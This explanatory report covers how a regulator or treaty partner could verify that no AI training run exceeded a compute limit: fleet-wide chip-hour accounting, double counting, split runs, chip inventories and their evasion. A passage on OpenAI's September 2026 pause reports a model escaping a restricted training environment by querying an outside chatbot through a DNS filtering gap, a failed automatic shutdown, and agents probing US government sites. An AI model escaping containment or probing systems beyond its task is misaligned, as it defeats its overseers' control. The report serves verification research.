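# Proving that a compute limit was not exceeded: fleet-wide accounting, double counting and the verification of absence

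## What it means to prove that a training run did not happen

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to produce an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Governments and researchers use the total as a rough proxy for how capable and risky a model may be, and several laws attach duties to models whose total exceeds a set threshold. A developer can produce records to show that it did a particular training run, but showing that it did no run above the limit is much harder, and most of the methods for doing so are still proposals or prototypes.

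The arithmetic happens on AI chips, which are processors specialised for this work, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) in large data centres. A strong chip can perform at most around 10^15 FLOP per second. At that rate, one chip would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, the figure in California's law, and ten thousand chips would need about four months. Real runs take longer because they don't keep their chips at peak rate. A large training run therefore needs a large fleet. A party's fleet is all the AI chips it owns, rents or controls, at every site. The party also uses its fleet for inference, which means running finished models for users, and for experiments and other work.

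*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares compute with the other things that large-scale AI consumes and gives reasons to count chips instead of the others. Electricity has too many other uses. Datasets and algorithms take up almost no space, so they are easy to hide. High-end chips have few other uses, and thousands of them in one place fill a building.

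### Thresholds in law

A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a training run is forbidden or triggers a legal duty. The thresholds in law as of December 2026 trigger duties. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, and its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act starts at 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, uses the same figure. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 also set a federal reporting threshold of 10^26, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Companies now use these numbers in their own rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* depends on the legal thresholds, although its Preparedness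 Framework, which sets out the company's own approach to severe risks, does not.

None of these laws requires a developer to prove that it stayed below the threshold. The developer adds up its own compute, and its duties begin if the total crosses the threshold. When a company reports nothing, regulators therefore can't tell from its silence whether it had anything to report. The European Commission can designate a model that nobody notified it about, but it first has to find out that the model exists.

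That may be tolerable for a reporting duty, but not for a treaty under which rival states agree to forbid runs above some size, since each side would gain by cheating while the other held back. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask how the US and Chinese governments would check each other, and assume that well-resourced states will try to get around whatever measures the agreement sets up. Most work on negative claims assumes this sort of adversary.

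### Two kinds of claim

Writers on verification borrow the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover, which could be a company or a government, makes a claim about its compute use, and the verifier checks that claim.

A prover who says "We trained model M with X FLOP" is making a positive claim. The prover can hand over the training code, the data and copies of the model saved during training, and the verifier can rerun a sample of the steps to see whether they give the recorded results. Only this one set of records has to be true, so the verifier doesn't need to know what the rest of the fleet was doing that month.

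Now suppose the prover says, "Last quarter we trained nothing above X." This is a negative claim. Write C(m) for the compute that went into model m, F for the prover's fleet and T for the period. The claim is then:

C(m) ≤ X for every model m trained on any part of F during T.

The word "every" makes this a statement about each chip, each hour and each workload, so a single omission can defeat it. The verifier also does not know F, only the chips that the prover has declared, and these are the same as F only if the prover has been honest about them too.

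More records of permitted training runs do not help prove that a forbidden run did not happen. A developer that did a forbidden run can leave it out and submit the same records as a developer that did not. If both would produce the same evidence, it cannot help a verifier tell them apart. The developer holds the records that would settle the question, and it is the only party with a reason to withhold them.

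A single engineer who worked on a hidden run could disprove the claim that no such run happened by revealing what the records leave out. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence among the methods closest to ready, but say it is unclear how effective any of them would be. The effectiveness of whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. Silence from the staff is some evidence that no hidden run took place, but it is weak evidence if ten carefully chosen people could have carried one out.

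The main proposed solution works like an alibi: a prover can show that its chips did no forbidden run by showing that they were idle or busy with other things. Scher and Thiergart describe three steps. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier confirms that the register is right, and the prover then demonstrates that too few chip-hours remain unaccounted for to allow a violation. (A chip-hour is one chip available for one hour.) *Balancing a fleet's capacity against its declared use* sets out this method, called compute accounting, as an equation.

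Fleet-wide accounting turns one negative claim into many positive ones. This is progress, because verifiers have some idea how to check positive claims, but it takes a lot of work. To rule out one training run, the verifier has to examine nearly everything else the fleet did, including customer traffic and abandoned experiments that don't interest regulators. Scher and Thiergart, who are hopeful about verification in general, still judged this goal difficult and thought that the vast majority of the approaches they surveyed needed years of research first.

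### Five ways for the claim to be false

A prover who says "nothing above X" can be wrong, by design or by accident, in five ways.

1. Hidden chips. The prover has chips that it never declared, and the run happened there. See *Counting the chips and looking for undeclared ones*.
2. Hidden work on known chips. The verifier knows about the chips, but the prover left some of their work out of its declarations. See *Estimating how much computing the chips did*.
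3. A false description of declared work. The prover declares a month of inference that was in fact a month of training. See *Checking that declared workloads really ran*.
4. One explanation used twice. A job really ran, on a thousand chips for a week, and the prover cites it to explain that week at one site and again at another. The second site's week is then free for anything. See *Keeping a ledger that counts each chip-hour once*.
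5. One large run presented as several small ones. The prover declares three runs of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, each below a limit of 10^26, but each picked up the model where the previous run left it. The finished model has 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP behind it. See *Adding up all the compute behind one model*, which also covers the rules on what belongs in the total.

Double use and splitting are easy to overlook because every declared job ran and every figure is right. A verifier who checks the jobs one at a time will find nothing wrong, and can detect the fault only by comparing the entries with each other.

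### Correct declarations and complete ones

Nuclear inspectors have long faced a similar problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency asks whether a state's declaration is correct, meaning that its contents are true, and whether it is complete, meaning that it omits nothing relevant. A company that accurately describes nine data centres and omits a tenth has made a correct but incomplete declaration. The omission doesn't matter if the claim is about a model trained in the third data centre, but it does if the claim is that no large run took place anywhere, because one could have taken place in the tenth.

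Baker and colleagues took this pair as their starting point and ended up with four subgoals for a verifier:

- 1A: the prover really did the work it declared, as it declared it.
- 1B: that work, truthfully described, obeys the rule.
- 2A: known clusters of AI chips did no large-scale work that the prover left undeclared.
- 2B: there are no undeclared large-scale clusters. Chips scattered over many small sites count as one cluster here if a single party controls them.

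Subgoal 1A is correctness, while 2A and 2B together make up completeness. Subgoal 1B is needed because a prover can be honest and still breach the limit, for example by openly declaring a run that exceeds it and hoping that nobody adds up the compute.

Hidden chips are a failure of 2B, hidden work is a failure of 2A, and false descriptions are a failure of 1A. Splitting a run belongs mostly under 1B, because the verifier has to notice that several truthful declarations add up to a violation. Double use has no category of its own. It is a failure of 2A because it leaves some known chips with hours that nothing explains, although it resembles a failure of 1A, even though the job in question did run.

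If all four subgoals hold, the prover cannot have broken the rule through large-scale use of AI chips. No verifier will be certain of all four, so the parties have to agree on how probable that conclusion must be. Baker and colleagues mention 90% as an example.

Narrower claims need less:

| Claim | 1A | 1B | 2A | 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We own no more than N chips" | – | – | – | needed |
| "We ran this workload as described" | needed | – | – | – |
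| "We trained nothing above X" | needed, with shortcuts | needed | needed | needed |

The verifier can take shortcuts with work that is not AI development. If it can establish that some chips did only inference, it does not need to check the details of that inference. Cloud providers might classify their customers' workloads reliably enough for this, or the hardware might lock chips into small groups that are impractical for training.

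A cap on chip ownership needs only one of the four subgoals in that table, and the verifier never has to look at anyone's code or data, but the cap would have to be very low. About 3,200 chips running for a year at peak rate reach 10^26 FLOP. At realistic efficiency, it would take perhaps two or three times as many. Frontier development was already nearing hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025, according to Baker and colleagues, so a cap low enough to rule out the forbidden run would also rule out most of the AI industry's ordinary business. Leaving the chips in place and forbidding only one use of them requires all four subgoals.

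All four also have to be strong, because a cheating prover needs only one way through and will pick the one where it is least likely to get caught. As a first approximation, the chance that the whole system detects a violation is the lowest of the four separate chances:

P(detection) ≈ min(p1A, p1B, p2A, p2B)

Suppose a verifier would catch a false description 95% of the time and hidden work 90% of the time, but a hidden cluster only 30% of the time. If cheats choose the method least likely to be caught, the system as a whole catches about 30% of them, and raising the 95% to 99% would not change that. This ignores how much more difficult and expensive it is to build a secret data centre than to submit a false description.

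It also ignores the possibility that a prover could split a forbidden run between hidden chips and unreported hours on known ones, staying below what the verifier can notice in either place. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer. If the limit is 10^26 FLOP and there are two places to hide, the verifier should test each for half the limit. This closes the gap in theory, but each additional hiding place means the verifier has to detect smaller amounts of compute, and some of its instruments are not very precise.

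### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI recently made a negative claim of its own. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published on 18 November 2026, explains how it handles its most advanced models. According to a Japanese news report on that document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

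OpenAI paused training because a model got out of a restricted training environment. The model sent questions to an outside chatbot through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) relays OpenAI's account that an alert came within 15 minutes and a person responded three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and another two and a half hours passed before someone stopped the run by hand. These are positive claims about one run, and one set of logs could confirm them.

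OpenAI's pause covered training, evaluations and the use of the most capable models with tools, but not the company's products. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), from a Beijing business newspaper, notes that ChatGPT and the public programming interface kept running. Someone monitoring the data centres' power supply would therefore have seen them busy whether or not training had stopped. The claim also has no FLOP figure. It depends on which models count as the "most capable", and OpenAI decides that.

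Even the start date is hard for outsiders to establish. OpenAI announced the pause on Friday 25 September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported for the Associated Press that the decision came hours after other disclosures that same day, whereas the later account has the pause beginning five days earlier. OpenAI may have stopped first and announced it afterwards, but the public reports do not establish whether it did. OpenAI could also choose the end date, since it had said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

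The published accounts describe no outside check. They mention an internal safety advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Outside access was conceivable, since the research groups METR and Redwood Research had produced their own reports on a worse escape in July, but investigating an incident is a different task from accounting for a fleet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, posted on 23 October, describes how the company strengthened its containment. This is relevant to whether a model could escape again, but the post contains little about what the chips were doing in the last week of September.

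There is no particular reason to think that OpenAI broke its pause. But to confirm that OpenAI kept to it, a verifier would have needed a list of every chip the company owned or rented, an account of what each chip did over those eleven days, and a way to test whether the work OpenAI described as serving customers really was. OpenAI took on four outside organisations as embedded assessors only in November, after the pause was over. One of them, Apollo Research, was to place six evaluators inside the company for four months. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports a complaint from Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, that OpenAI now takes the full scope of the assessment to be "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls that a mischaracterisation. Even complete access to one model's training would have left the rest of the fleet unexamined.

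## Balancing a fleet's capacity against its declared use

Compute accounting turns the prover's alibi into a subtraction, done for one fleet over one period:

unexplained remainder = capacity − verified use − verified idle time − time on chips that could not have taken part

All quantities are in chip-hours. Capacity is the number of hours each chip spent in the fleet, summed over all chips. Verified use is the total for the declared workloads that the verifier has checked. If capacity minus verified use is less than the forbidden run would need, the fleet's chips could not have carried out that run.

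Take a fleet of 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, over 90 days, under a training limit of 10^26 FLOP.

capacity = 100,000 × 90 × 24 = 2.16 × 10^8 chip-hours

Suppose a training run keeps its chips at 40% of their peak rate. One chip-hour then yields 0.4 × 10^15 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP, and a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 6.9 × 10^7 chip-hours, or 32% of the fleet's capacity. If the prover can account for more than 68% of the fleet's chip-hours, too few remain for such a run. The 40% is an assumption (*Estimating how much computing the chips did* explains how a verifier might choose the figure). A more efficient cheat would need fewer chip-hours. At 50% of the peak rate, the same run takes 26% of capacity.

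This test treats all the unexplained hours in the remainder as if the prover could pool them, even when they are made up of ten-minute gaps on thousands of different chips. It can rule out a forbidden run but can't prove that one happened. A remainder of 40% shows only that there was room for such a run, and an honest company with bad records can fail the test.

Honest companies can also be left with unexplained hours when the verifier converts a job's FLOP into chip-hours. The verifier can't just accept the hours the prover booked, because the prover could finish a job in three weeks, record it as four and use the spare week for something else. Baker and colleagues suggest dividing the job's verified FLOP by the FLOP an efficiently run chip would perform in an hour. At 40% utilisation, a declared job of 3 × 10^25 FLOP accounts for 2.1 × 10^7 chip-hours. If the prover's software achieved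 only 30%, the job took 2.8 × 10^7 chip-hours, and the difference, about 3% of the fleet's capacity, goes into the remainder even though the prover did nothing improper.

### How the idea developed

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes verifying that no forbidden training run happened partly by proving which other runs did. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) held in their memory. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips rather than calculate a total for the fleet. For each snapshot they found, the prover would have to produce a record of the training that led to it. This requirement would cover small runs too, because an unexplained snapshot could have come from a run of any size.

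Shavit had no reliable way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, on the same chips. He therefore exempted some chips, and his guarantee covered only those that the prover let the verifier monitor. In a full balance, exempt chips would count towards the remainder unless the verifier could account for them some other way. Baker and colleagues point out that the prover could move non-AI work off the AI chips and onto ordinary processors.

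Scher and Thiergart added the grand total that Shavit's scheme lacked, and they distinguished two ways to rule out that a chip-hour was used in a large training run. A prover can show what the chip was doing, or show that it could not have been part of such a run. The second method avoids the efficiency problem because it doesn't depend on how many operations a declared job actually took.

Baker and colleagues also call this kind of balance "compute accounting". They note that Heim and colleagues (2024) had used the term more narrowly, for estimating how much compute one customer consumed on a particular cluster. That estimate can supply an entry in the balance, but it can't show what the provider's other chips were doing.

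Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe a version of this accounting built into the hardware. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which would sign receipts stating which device did what computation, on which data and when. If the receipts add up to the full capacity of the data centres, the prover can claim that no model above the threshold was trained on those devices. The processors can combine the receipts into that single claim without revealing their contents. The devices do not exist yet. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security.

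Scher and Thiergart wrote their report at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *Summary* (2026) lists much the same methods: logging what the chips do, re-running a fraction of it on hardware that both sides trust, and classifying workloads by power draw and network traffic. Without methods like these, a verifier has little confirmed use to subtract from the fleet's capacity. Scher and Thiergart estimated that developing compute accounting itself would take less than a year, but that developing the methods for re-running workloads would take one to five years and the secure enclosures two to five.

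### Dividing one fleet among several methods

No single method has to cover every chip. Scher and Thiergart illustrate this with a hypothetical stock of compute divided among different kinds of monitoring, each giving the verifier different information. The example below divides the fleet of 100,000 chips in the same way, using invented shares.

| Share of capacity | Chip-hours | How the verifier clears it | What the verifier learns |
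|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.16 × 10^7 | Power readings from chips that are switched off | The chips did nothing |
| 35% | 7.56 × 10^7 | Re-running samples of declared workloads | The chips did the declared work |
| 30% | 6.48 × 10^7 | Limits on the connections between small groups of chips | The chips could not usefully join a large run |
| 15% | 3.24 × 10^7 | Comparing power and network patterns with those of approved work | The chips were probably doing approved work |
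| 10% | 2.16 × 10^7 | Nothing | Unexplained |

At 40% utilisation, the unexplained tenth could supply about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a third of the limit. The prover passes.

How safely it passes depends on the weaker rows. Scher and Thiergart think a state could disguise training as inference by running it perhaps 20% slower, unless inspectors have first seen the code and recorded what the approved work looks like. If the verifier stops trusting those patterns, the remainder rises to 25%. That is still too small for the run, which needs 32% at 40% utilisation. At 50% utilisation the run needs only 26%, which leaves a margin of about one percentage point. Baker and colleagues say developers already commonly achieve 50% in training.

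If the connection limits failed as well, 55% of the fleet would be unexplained, and the accounting could no longer rule out a breach of the compute limit. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports a prototype of such limits that "lacks realism in various ways", so a verifier would be unwise to rely heavily on them yet.

Switching chips off is the most dependable way to rule them out. An inspector can check a data centre's power supply and any on-site generators, which Scher and Thiergart consider feasible within a year. It is also the most expensive method, because the chips earn nothing while they are off. Some chips could instead be designed so that they cannot be used for training. According to MIRI, chips now sold for inference would probably be inefficient at the main stage of training, if they worked at all, but a determined state might use them anyway. A verifier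 could exclude such chips from the account only if they had been deliberately designed to prevent training.

### Why a fixed threshold gets harder to police

A run of 10^26 FLOP needs the same 6.9 × 10^7 chip-hours however many chips the prover owns, as long as the chips are equally fast. As the fleet grows, the run becomes a smaller part of it:

| Chips in the fleet | Capacity over 90 days, in chip-hours | Share needed for 10^26 FLOP |
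|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.16 × 10^7 | 321% |
| 100,000 | 2.16 × 10^8 | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.16 × 10^9 | 3.2% |
| 10,000,000 | 2.16 × 10^10 | 0.32% |

A prover with 10,000 chips couldn't finish the run within a quarter even if it used the whole fleet. If it had a million chips, it would have to account for almost 97% of what they did. Faster chips also increase the share it must account for, because tripling each chip's peak rate would cut the chip-hours needed for the run to a third.

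Explaining 97% of a fleet may be impossible rather than merely expensive. If the verifier's estimate of total use could be wrong by 5%, that error alone is larger than the run it is looking for, and checking more workloads does not remove it. (*Deciding whether the unexplained remainder is small enough* covers statistical error.)

The same ratio affects Shavit's random inspections, but it mostly raises the number of inspections needed. To have a 90% chance of catching a violation of a 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP limit within 30 days, his verifier would have to inspect about 60 chips a year in a fleet of 100,000 and about 6,000 in a fleet of 10 million, which is still manageable. The guarantee applies to runs of at least twice the limit, since a snapshot taken before a run reaches the limit doesn't show a violation. Inspectors would also need to trust the snapshots and match each one to a genuine training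 record, and Shavit left the matching problem open.

Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably can't prevent runs of a fixed size forever, because chips become faster and more numerous, and better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute. They suggest that verification should instead cover the largest runs of the day, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. If governments needed more time, they could restrict the manufacture and purchase of chips, at considerable cost.

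Raising the threshold as fleets grow would keep the accounting manageable, but it would also permit runs above the original threshold. This defeats the purpose of the limit if the danger comes from a particular level of capability.

### Carrying the remainder forward

A training run can span several accounting periods. Suppose the 100,000-chip fleet has an unexplained remainder of 10% every quarter. Each quarter easily passes the test, because the forbidden run needs 32% of a quarter's capacity. But the unexplained chip-hours add up to 6.48 × 10^7 after three quarters, and early in the fourth they exceed the 6.9 × 10^7 that the run needs. A prover could save the partly trained model at the end of each quarter, resume training in the next, and finish the run without failing a test.

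The verifier therefore has to add the old remainder to the new one. If the prover is replacing its chips, the verifier should carry the balance forward in FLOP rather than chip-hours, because an hour on next year's chip may provide as much compute as several hours on today's.

Shorter accounting periods don't help. Over 30 days, the run would need 96% of the fleet, so nearly any monthly account would look safe by itself. Over a year, with the same chips and the same limit, it would need only about 8%. Frequent accounts are still useful for finding problems early, provided that the verifier carries the balance forward from one period to the next.

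It is hard to decide how long the verifier should carry a remainder. If old hours never expire, small errors will eventually make an honest prover fail, because a remainder of 2% a quarter would add up to a full run after four years. If hours expire after one year, a prover can keep a remainder of 7% a quarter and always pass. Seven percent of this fleet is 7,000 chips, which could finish the forbidden run in about fourteen months. An agreement could accept that risk on the grounds that a model trained so slowly would be out of date when it was finished. It could also require provers to keep their records so they can still explain old hours when a verifier asks.

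Random inspections handle slow runs better. In Shavit's scheme, a prover who spreads a run over more time needs fewer chips, but inspectors get more chances to sample each chip. He calculated that stretching the run improves the prover's chance of escaping detection by less than 5%.

### Whose chips count

The equation also depends on where the verifier draws the boundary of the fleet. A separate account for each data centre would be the simplest to check, because inspectors visit sites, but it could miss a run split across several of them. If the 100,000 chips are spread evenly over ten sites, no single site could do a run of 10^26 FLOP in a quarter. All ten would pass with no records at all, although together they could do three such runs. Scher and Thiergart expect cheats to try this kind of distributed training, and warn that sites with a few thousand chips, or even hundreds, may need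 monitoring.

A company-wide account closes that gap if it includes the chips the company rents. It does not detect a run to which several companies each contribute a little, which is a particular worry when a government can order them to cooperate. Shavit proposes treating all the parties as one large prover. He calculated that policing a limit of 10^25 FLOP across 10 million chips, each three times as fast as those in the example, would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, that would require about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

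Adding up a whole country's chips makes it harder for companies to hide a joint run, but it also makes the forbidden run a smaller share of the total. With 10 million chips, the verifier would have to account for 99.7% of a quarter's capacity to rule out such a run. It makes sense to keep accounts at more than one level, so that a verifier can clear the companies with little unexplained capacity and good records, then concentrate on the capacity that the others could have pooled.

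If a company sells a chip halfway through the quarter, the chip should count toward the seller's capacity until the handover and the buyer's afterwards. If the verifier lets the seller remove it before the buyer adds it, the hours in between go uncounted. Shavit proposes a directory of every chip and its owner, and would hold the most recent holder responsible for chips that disappear on their way from the factory.

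Broken chips reduce capacity from the day they fail. If 2,000 of the 100,000 fail on day 30, the fleet loses 2.9 × 10^6 chip-hours, a little over 1%. The verifier should see the dead chips before accepting the deduction, since the prover could write off working chips and use them in secret. In Shavit's plan, the loss or destruction of many of one owner's chips can trigger an investigation.

Rented chips are harder to account for because the owner knows which chips the customer had, but the customer knows how they were used. Suppose the owner of the example fleet rents out 30,000 chips, or 30% of its capacity, for the whole quarter. That is nearly enough for the forbidden run. If the owner can deduct those chip-hours and the customer files no account, they go unexplained. If both parties use the same job to explain their chip-hours, it is counted twice, a problem covered in *Keeping a ledger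 that counts each chip-hour once*. The safest rule is to count rented chips in the owner's capacity until a verified workload from the customer explains their use.

### Audits from cloud logs and bills

Cloud providers already keep billing records of who rented what. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose using these records for "compute provisioning audits". They have in mind a possible future rule under which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers export controls, would let foreign providers buy American chips only if the providers limit how much compute they sell to certain customers.

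The provider would first gather its allocation logs, bills and usage data, and link them to each customer. It would then calculate:

compute in FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

A customer who used 20,000 of the example chips for 60 days at 40% utilisation would have consumed 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the provider can't measure utilisation, it can apply a default figure to the billed hours or make an estimate from power consumption. If the default were 40% but the chips really ran at 50%, the provider would underestimate the customer's use, which would be 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

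Next, the provider adds up the chip-hours used by each customer's jobs and compares the sum with the hours it billed. In the example, the bill should show 2.88 × 10^7 chip-hours. If the jobs account for only 2.3 × 10^7, about a fifth of the rented time has no recorded job. The customer may have paid for chips that sat idle, or the log may be incomplete. Twice a year, the provider would send the totals and supporting records to BIS or an accredited auditor.

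A customer's total compute use sets an upper limit on the size of any run it could have done. If a customer used 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP on one provider's chips in a given period, the verifier can rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP on those chips in that period without seeing any code. But the customer could have rented as much from each of two other providers, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want providers to share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

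Comparing the log with billed hours can reveal a job missing from the log, but not a job missing from both the log and the bill, and the provider may never bill anyone for its own work. To account for the whole fleet's capacity, the verifier would also have to compare billed hours with the capacity of all the installed chips and require an explanation for the unbilled hours.

The provider would also do every step itself, from collecting the logs to submitting the report. If it were helping the customer cheat, it could alter the log and the bill together so that they still matched. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that most of their mechanisms depend to some degree on trusting the exporter or the chip owner. They rate these audits as moderately effective, based on their own judgement rather than any test, and say they could be in place within about a year. The rules the audits would enforce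 are further off, since BIS did not directly regulate cloud access as of July 2026.

Baker and colleagues suggest making providers responsible for reporting violations by their customers. Prompt reporting would shift suspicion to the customer, and silence could make the provider look complicit. This gives an independent company a reason to be honest, but it would do little to restrain a provider acting for the government that ordered the run. In that case, the verifier needs figures that the provider did not supply, starting with its own count of the chips.

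## Counting the chips and looking for undeclared ones

The balance covers only the chips on the prover's list. At 40% utilisation, the forbidden run in the example needs about 32,000 chips for the full 90 days. A prover that owns 132,000 chips and declares 100,000 could therefore account for every hour on the declared chips and do the run on the other 32,000 in a building the verifier doesn't know about. The verifier has to establish that the list is complete, by following chips forward from the factories that made them or by searching for places where undeclared chips might be running.

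### Following a chip from factory to scrapyard

An inventory begins with an expected number for each owner, which inspectors compare with what they find:

chips that should be present = chips held at the start + chips received − chips passed on − chips destroyed

Factory records give the total that all the owners' numbers should add up to. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the steps around fabrication are even more concentrated, since Taiwan's TSMC dominates advanced packaging and only three firms make high-bandwidth memory. A verifier with access to all these factories and firms could compare their figures, since a factory that hid 10,000 finished chips would also have to hide the memory inside them. This works well for new chips but much less well for the millions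 already sold, which nobody tracked centrally.

To find undeclared chips, the verifier needs sales records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty, would require owners to report their chips. The reports would then be checked against several years of sales by manufacturers and distributors. Scher and colleagues expect this to reveal even classified government projects, because those projects probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. But chips become harder to trace with each resale. According to Avellar and Grunewald, a few big distributors sell to a diffuse global network of small resellers, documents can be forged, and shell companies can hide the real buyer. They rate document checks as low in effectiveness.

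Customs statistics are a useful outside check because two governments record the same shipment. Juniewicz (2026), in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. That gap is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't identify any particular chips, and customs agencies sometimes classify the same goods differently for innocent reasons.

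Inspectors then visit a site, read a random sample of serial numbers and compare them with the register. This confirms only that the labels were there that day. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly replaced equipment that was already gone with non-working replica servers bearing manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald suggest switching on some of the chips and verifying their identity with the secret cryptographic key that each one contains. They also propose random return requests, in which the owner has 24 to 48 hours to deliver a particular chip to a place such as the nearest US embassy.

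The same keys also allow remote location checks. A server at a known place sends a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from within 1,500 km. A slow reply proves little, because the owner can add delay. Owners might also use private high-speed links to mislead a verifier who estimates distances from ordinary internet speeds, and anyone who extracts a chip's key can use another device to answer for it. Researchers have built a rudimentary version for NVIDIA's H100 chip, and NVIDIA is developing its own. Even a perfect version would locate only chips that are installed, connected and on the register. It would miss undeclared chips because they never receive a challenge.

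Disposal is the last entry and is easy to neglect. Inspectors should see the broken chips, match the serial numbers and watch the destruction. They can also check whether the number reported broken is plausible. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 would lose 450 a year, so an owner who wrote off 5,000 in a year would need to explain the excess. The benchmark is rough because it is based on only about five replacements a year.

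### Counting every site at once

Suppose the 100,000 chips are supposed to be at ten sites, with 10,000 at each, and the prover has moved everything at the tenth site to a secret building. Inspectors count the first site on a Monday. Over the next two weeks, the prover trucks those chips to the tenth site, where the inspectors count them again. The total comes to 100,000 although only 90,000 chips are at declared sites. (*Keeping a ledger that counts each chip-hour once* covers the equivalent trick with computing jobs.)

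If the inspectors record every serial number, they will notice the repeats, unless the prover has changed the labels. If they read the serial numbers of only 100 randomly chosen chips at each site, there is about a 37% chance that no chip appears in both samples.

Nuclear inspectors call it "borrowing" when a state that has diverted material from one facility fills the gap with material from another during an inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can respond by inspecting the facilities at the same time, or by sealing the material it has counted so that nobody can move it unnoticed before the count is finished.

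Both methods could work for chips, with adjustments. Ten teams could visit ten sites on the same morning, but several hundred sites would need more inspectors than anyone is likely to have. Seals allow a slower count, but chips in use need repairs, and at the rate above, a fleet of 100,000 would need more than one replacement a day. A better option would be to seal all but one of the exits from the server rooms and record whatever passes through the open one. Avellar and Grunewald propose cameras that each sit within another camera's view, possibly combined with laser scanners that detect movement around the equipment. The lasers would help against AI-generated video, because a cheat would have to fake both systems consistently. If every chip could answer a location challenge, the verifier could poll the whole fleet within the same minute, and the prover would gain nothing by trucking chips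 between sites during the count.

An audit of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out chips, shows why timing matters. NVIDIA checked the company's chips in late 2025 at the US government's request. Megaspeed had reportedly imported at least 136,000, but NVIDIA found only about 86,000, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Two of the eight data-centre operators that NVIDIA named as visited said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. NVIDIA later visited more warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, but did not say how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling. NVIDIA may well be right, but to confirm this, an outsider would need the serial numbers from both rounds to check that no chips were counted twice. The first count fell short by about 50,000 chips, and that many chips like those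 in the example could do the forbidden run in about 58 days.

### Tracking chips or searching for data centres

Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking chips rather than data centres, which are the focus of much of the writing on compute governance. They doubt that anyone could reliably find the modest sites over which a cheating state might spread its run (*Ruling chips out by limiting their connections* covers how well this works). A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and hundreds of data centres already have more capacity.

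Scher and Thiergart also think a search for data centres would cover too many buildings that aren't used for AI. In 2024, over 80% of data-centre electricity went to other work. Some of those buildings run classified government networks, and states would resist admitting foreign inspectors, even to check for AI chips. Monitoring fewer than 20 chip factories is simpler. Still, Scher and Thiergart recommend doing both, and they think a search might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips.

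Tracking cannot find a chip that disappeared before the tracking started. Koopmanschap and Barten reason that a verifier who follows every new chip needs to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. They also conclude that this search determines whether verification succeeds, since without it the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show. They don't infer that research money should go to the search, because progress may be easier elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart therefore have the much stronger argument about chips that don't exist yet, but verifiers still have to search for those already in circulation.

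### What satellites and power meters can find

Large sites are hard to miss. The research group Epoch AI finds them through news reports, company announcements and satellite images, then estimates their power and computing capacity from the images, permits and disclosures, according to its *Methodology*. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one NVIDIA H100, or about one chip in the example fleet. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, estimates that the Nebraska site has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of power for its computers, based partly on modelling the cooling equipment.

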